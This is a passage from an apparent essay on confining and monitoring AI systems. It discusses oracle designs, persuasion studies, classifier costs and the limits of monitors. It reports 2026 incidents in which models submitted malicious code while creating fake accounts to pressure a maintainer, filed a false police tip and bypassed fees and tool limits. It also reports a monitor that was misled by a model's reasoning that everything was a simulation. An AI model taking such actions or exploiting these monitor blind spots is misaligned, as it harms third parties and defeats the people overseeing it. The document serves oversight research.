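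People could also read the system's messages without replying. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, so switching to a single message would remove about 30% of the effect on opinions. That would help, but most of the effect would remain, and readers could no longer ask the system to explain an answer.

Shorter and slower replies have a similar effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The limits took away about 4 of its 14 points and cut its average reply from 294 words to 55, so a developer who imposed them would lose about four fifths of each reply.

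There is less evidence about how long each reader should serve. If each session had one chance in 1,000 of persuading the reader, the chance of it happening at least once in 250 daily sessions would be 22%. That overstates the danger if some people never give in, since a reader who has refused 200 times is probably one of them. In that case the developer should use few readers and choose them well. But if anyone's resistance wears down with time, the developer should use more readers for shorter periods. The role-plays weakly suggest that time matters. Datawitch gave in well after the two hours were up, and Tuxedage thought he might have beaten Alexei if Alexei had not had to leave. But frequent rotation brings in new readers, who, like newly assigned telephone monitors in federal prisons, may miss what an experienced one would notice.

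A compulsory delay seems less burdensome. One gatekeeper who released Tuxedage no longer endorsed the decision after thinking about it, but by then the game was over. A developer could require anyone who recommends wider access to stop talking to the system and confirm the recommendation a few days later. The experiments show that much of the effect on opinions fades within a month, but they don't show how much fades in a few days.

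A second reader can help even if it can't block anything. Wachowiak and colleagues had an AI adviser follow the conversation and privately warn the user of possible manipulation. This reduced the hidden-goal AI's success from 65.4% to 30.4%, although the adviser was the weaker model. The improvement was smallest, and not statistically significant, when people were choosing whom to hire. The adviser also raised false alarms about honest assistants, and the share of people who made the appropriate decision with one fell by 8.6 percentage points.

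Replacing the human reader with a program would not remove the problem. In simulations where models made the decisions, capable models with a hidden goal succeeded 34.7% of the time, and 12.3% of the time when there was an adviser.

Two readers who watch the same conversation may influence each other. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), participants found an AI more persuasive when a second listener, also an AI, was persuaded than when that listener resisted. The study measured how persuasive the AI seemed, not what participants did afterwards, but the result is still a reason to have each reader record a judgement before learning the other's.

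## AI systems with restricted access and monitored output, 2025 to 2026

Carefully choosing who reads an AI system's text limits who can act on it. Designers can also limit the text itself or the system's reasons for writing anything harmful, and *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes one design for each.

They deliberately make the pessimistic assumption that the system wants to get out, may be arbitrarily intelligent, and has at least one possible answer that would lead to its release. If its output is unrestricted, it will write that answer.

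### Choosing from a list of approved answers

A low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a list of answers that people have already approved, which in the most extreme version are just yes and no. By the same formula as for hidden messages, an oracle with 1,000 approved answers can send at most log₂ 1,000, or just under 10, bits per answer. A 300-word essay whose writer has four reasonable choices for each word can carry 600 bits, so the oracle would have to answer about 60 questions to send as much.

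An answer chosen from a list of 1,000 carries about ten bits, which is still more than the Aryan Brotherhood needed to start a war. The protection comes mostly from the people who wrote the list and decided that none of its answers could do harm. At five minutes an answer, one person could check all 1,000 in about two weeks. But two answers in a row can form a million combinations, which would take one person about 40 years to check at the same pace.

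Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the developers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. A single oracle could do the same if it maximized its total reward over many questions. The developers therefore have to settle each answer and its reward before they ask anything else, and the best questions are those they can split into parts and check separately.

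The oracle must also be unable to make its own answer come true. Suppose the list is of companies, and the oracle scores 1 for naming the one whose shares do best next week, 0 for the worst, and something in between for the others. If investors buy whatever it names, it can pick a company almost at random and be right. Some questions have no obvious score, such as which of several research projects deserves money. For those, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that the developers fund both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out.

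A list of possible answers works well for a doctor choosing among licensed drugs. It can't include a drug, proof or computer program that nobody has thought of yet, and those are much of what people want from a very capable system. The oracle also can't explain its choice, so readers who doubt it can't examine the reasoning.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle may write at any length. Before each question, its developers arrange for a random event, which they call an erasure, to happen with some small probability. What follows depends on whether it happens:

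- If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read its answer.
- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits until the truth is known and rewards the oracle for how close it came.

The oracle can earn a reward only for an answer that no one reads, so an answer that tricks a reader earns nothing.

The scoring has to favour honest answers. Let *F* be the quantity that the developers want to know, such as a share price in three months, and *o* the oracle's answer. One suitable score is −(*F* − *o*)². If *o* doesn't affect *F*, the average score is

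−Var(*F*) − (E(*F*) − *o*)²,

where E(*F*) is the average value that the oracle expects and Var(*F*) measures its uncertainty. The oracle can change only the second term, and it does best by answering E(*F*). Because only erased answers earn anything, it gives the value it expects in a world where nobody reads the answer.

Readers may want to know what will happen once a prediction is public, rather than what would have happened if nobody had seen it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company made its normal profit. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its normal profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict normal profits almost perfectly, so a company with a public prediction of 6 made 7.8. Publishing a prediction of 10.5 for that company would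 have produced a profit of exactly 10.5, but the design is meant to prevent predictions from influencing outcomes in this way.

The method is also slow. If the developers erase one answer in 100, the oracle learns from only one question in 100, and they have to do without that answer. They can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first would have to allow for the effect of the second's answer. The correct answer also has to become known later, either on its own or through a test that somebody runs. Asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment even when they never see the oracle's answer.

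The list of approved answers limits a system regardless of its aims. The counterfactual design works only if the system's sole aim is to get reward for its current answer, and if it can't deceive the automatic scorer. Developers train today's language models on many kinds of task and have no reliable way to check that a model's aims are so narrow. I would trust the list more for a system whose aims are unknown, even though it allows much less output.

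### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

The models in the best-documented incidents of 2026 had far more freedom than either oracle, because they had tools and were not confined to text.

From 25 to 28 July, AISI tested how well several models could attack computer systems, including Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. The models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Across all the models, AISI counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts, according to the technical report that the software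 developer Simon Willison quoted in August. An OpenAI model was responsible for a few of these (Willison, 2026).

In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Someone publicly warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer rejected it, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no harm to anyone. AISI was unsure how far the model had recognised that the people were real.

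AISI said this was not an escape, because AISI itself had provided the internet access. Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" for the same reason. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether confinement would have worked. It is better evidence of what a capable model may do when only its instructions restrain it. Mythos 5 had no outside allies like a prisoner's gang, so it invented supporters. A model confined to text could have written the same messages but would have needed a person to open the accounts and send them.

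AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cyber tests. It said it was building real-time monitoring and more precise network controls. It also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and bypassed limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the security incidents it had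 reported earlier that year.

Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police form, claiming to remember somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and no investigator had received it.

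Anthropic thought the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone for its own purposes. That seems plausible given the task. It also means that a system can produce a harmful message without being hostile, and a monitor looking for signs of hostility could easily let a message like this one through.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not mentioned forms. A list of prohibitions allows whatever its writers forgot to include. The low-bandwidth oracle instead gets a list of permitted actions. If that list omits something, it blocks useful work, which people usually notice much sooner than 72 days.

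The delay also shows the limits of logging. Anthropic had a record of the message all along, much as federal prisons had copies of Arabic letters that nobody had translated. After finding the tip and the other cases, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some tests offline and stopped running others. It also said that new screening software had blocked every case in the report when tested on them. This result is encouraging, although the software's developers already knew what it had to find.

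Anthropic disclosed all this itself, which compares well with the prisons that learned about their inmates' letters from outsiders. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, told TechCrunch that the disclosure was encouraging but underlined the need for independent verification. His concern is reasonable, because probably nobody outside the company would have traced the tip to a model.

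### The price of reading everything

Software can read every message for much less than it would cost to employ people to do it. The clearest published costs are for a safeguard that Anthropic developed to stop users from obtaining instructions for making weapons, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). One program checks the user's request, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a written description of what is and isn't allowed.

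In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get past the model's training, the safeguard cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. At a million harmless requests a day, the model would refuse 3,800 more of them.

A second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced both the computing required and the refusals of ordinary requests. A first check, which uses little computing, screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second check that uses more. The developers report that this and other changes cut the computing to a fortieth of what their full-strength check needed when it read everything, and that the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. To take invented numbers, if the first check uses 1% as much computing as the second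 and passes on 2% of exchanges, the two together use 3% as much as running the second check on every exchange. The weakness is that the second check cannot catch anything the first one misses.

People could not review every exchange at a realistic cost. At two minutes each, a million exchanges would take more than 4,000 people a full eight-hour shift to review, and most users would not wait for them to finish. Even federal prisons, which handle far fewer calls, gave up on listening to all of them.

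False alarms also affect different people in prisons and in AI systems. Flagging a harmless call takes a few minutes of a prison officer's time, and the caller may never know. When software blocks a harmless answer, the user loses it immediately and usually has nobody to appeal to. A developer with enough human reviewers can therefore tolerate many more false alarms if it sends flagged messages to them than if it blocks the messages automatically.

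None of these figures is an error rate for a boxed system. The safeguard looks for known subjects in conversations with users who want forbidden information. Output monitoring for a box would have to find messages that the model itself had a reason to disguise, whatever their subject. It could miss far more than 4.4% of them, and nobody has measured the rate.

### What the software would have caught

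Some evidence about screening a model's own misconduct comes from Anthropic. In September 2026 it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic then ran several kinds of screening software over the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

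| Software | Mythos 5 | An unnamed internal model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that stop cyberattacks | Flagged over 40% of steps | Flagged over 40% of steps | Flagged over 40% of steps |
| A check on each action before it runs | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 7% | Would have denied 55% |
| A monitor that reads the record afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged the incident, but only because the model had described the harm | Flagged about 50% of actions |

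The first row looks best because a single flag is enough to end a session, but its classifiers also flagged the exercise's opening instructions, before the model had done anything. They stop nearly everything that looks like an attack, including attacks a tester has requested, so testers switch them off. A model may therefore be screened least when people are testing how dangerous it is.

The check in the second row did badly on the internal model, perhaps because it had instructions not to block the normal moves of a security exercise. A model can also continue its task after an action is denied. Mythos 5 often tried something similar after a denial, though Anthropic saw only fairly simple changes and thought the check would broadly have stopped it.

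Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a stricter check that the company has since added for its test environments. The check looks for attempts to break out of a test or signs of unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, which can prevent harm, then ends the task and alerts a person. It reliably caught the behaviour in the three incidents, but Anthropic was again testing it on cases it already knew about.

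### Blind spots that a reader can share

The monitor in the last row of the table was itself a Claude model. In the Mythos 5 incident, it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic hid that reasoning from the monitor, it flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

Different models from one company can share weaknesses, much as copies of one model do, because they are likely to have learned from much of the same text and through similar training. People miss things too. They get tired, and prison staff often heard only part of a call or didn't speak the language. But human mistakes are less likely to coincide with the model's. A human reader who knew nothing about security exercises might have asked why a simulation contained so many real companies.

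Software that reads every message loses the main advantage of doing so if it never recognises one kind of harmful message, because it will miss that kind however often it is sent. Prison monitors who heard only 3.5% of calls had a better chance of catching a prisoner who kept calling, since each call was another one they might hear.

The cheapest remedy is to have people also read a small random sample of exchanges, including ones the software has passed. If a system handles a million exchanges a day, reading one in 1,000 at two minutes each would take about 33 hours, the daily work of just over four people. They would have a fair chance of noticing repeated misconduct of a kind the software never flagged, and the developer could then correct the software.

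Software is much better at searching old records. Anthropic first used it to search roughly 141,000 records of security tests for possible incidents. That search missed some tests that also had internet access, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first pass selected 9.2 million records with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. One person working full-time would need about 150 years to read them at two minutes each, and a record of a model that worked for ten hours or more would take far longer than two minutes to read.

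The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Since the software found the known incidents, this is fairly good evidence that there were no more of the same kind, but it is weaker evidence about other kinds. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI models, access to the records and to employees for its own investigation. METR may notice things that neither Claude nor Anthropic thought to look for.

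### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In November 2026, Mills reported for Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). She drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Faisal, who summarises her report in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (2026), staff were debating whether the companies should keep future models for internal use, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.

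The sources said some of the models were hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. These claims are difficult to judge without knowing what the tests were. Two dozen people are too few to show how common the fear is in companies with thousands of employees, though they may include those who know the models best. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought training should stop.

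OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. According to Mills, Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Keeping a model internal removes some dangers. Criminals can't ask it for help, and it can't look for sympathisers among millions of users. The company can also withdraw it without facing customers who have grown attached to it, as OpenAI had to when it withdrew GPT-4o.

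But Anthropic's own record supports its statement, because in two cases a model affected people outside the company without any member of the public using it. The false tip came from an internal test. In another case in the October report, which Bot Mutiny describes, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee while one of Anthropic's researchers was using the model for a statistics project.

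A model that is kept from the public but works freely on the company's own computers is something like a prisoner who helps run the prison. Its readers are also all insiders, who may be able to give it more computing power, connect it to another system or put its code into the company's software. Boxing the model would require the company to restrict those actions even for its own staff, which would take away much of the reason for using it internally.

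Fewer outsiders would be able to notice mistakes, too. In the AISI test, a member of the public warned that the code was malicious. Harm that stays within a company's own systems may be visible only to people whose work depends on the model. The company could compensate by giving outside evaluators regular access, but this would carry some risk of leaks, and evaluators would still see only what they know to ask for.

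Selling narrower products is the option closest to the low-bandwidth oracle. A company could, for example, let a powerful model check proofs or rank existing drugs, with no tools or open-ended conversation. Customers would get much less than from a general assistant, and the company would earn less. The company would still have to confine the full model, because the product's restrictions apply only to customers.
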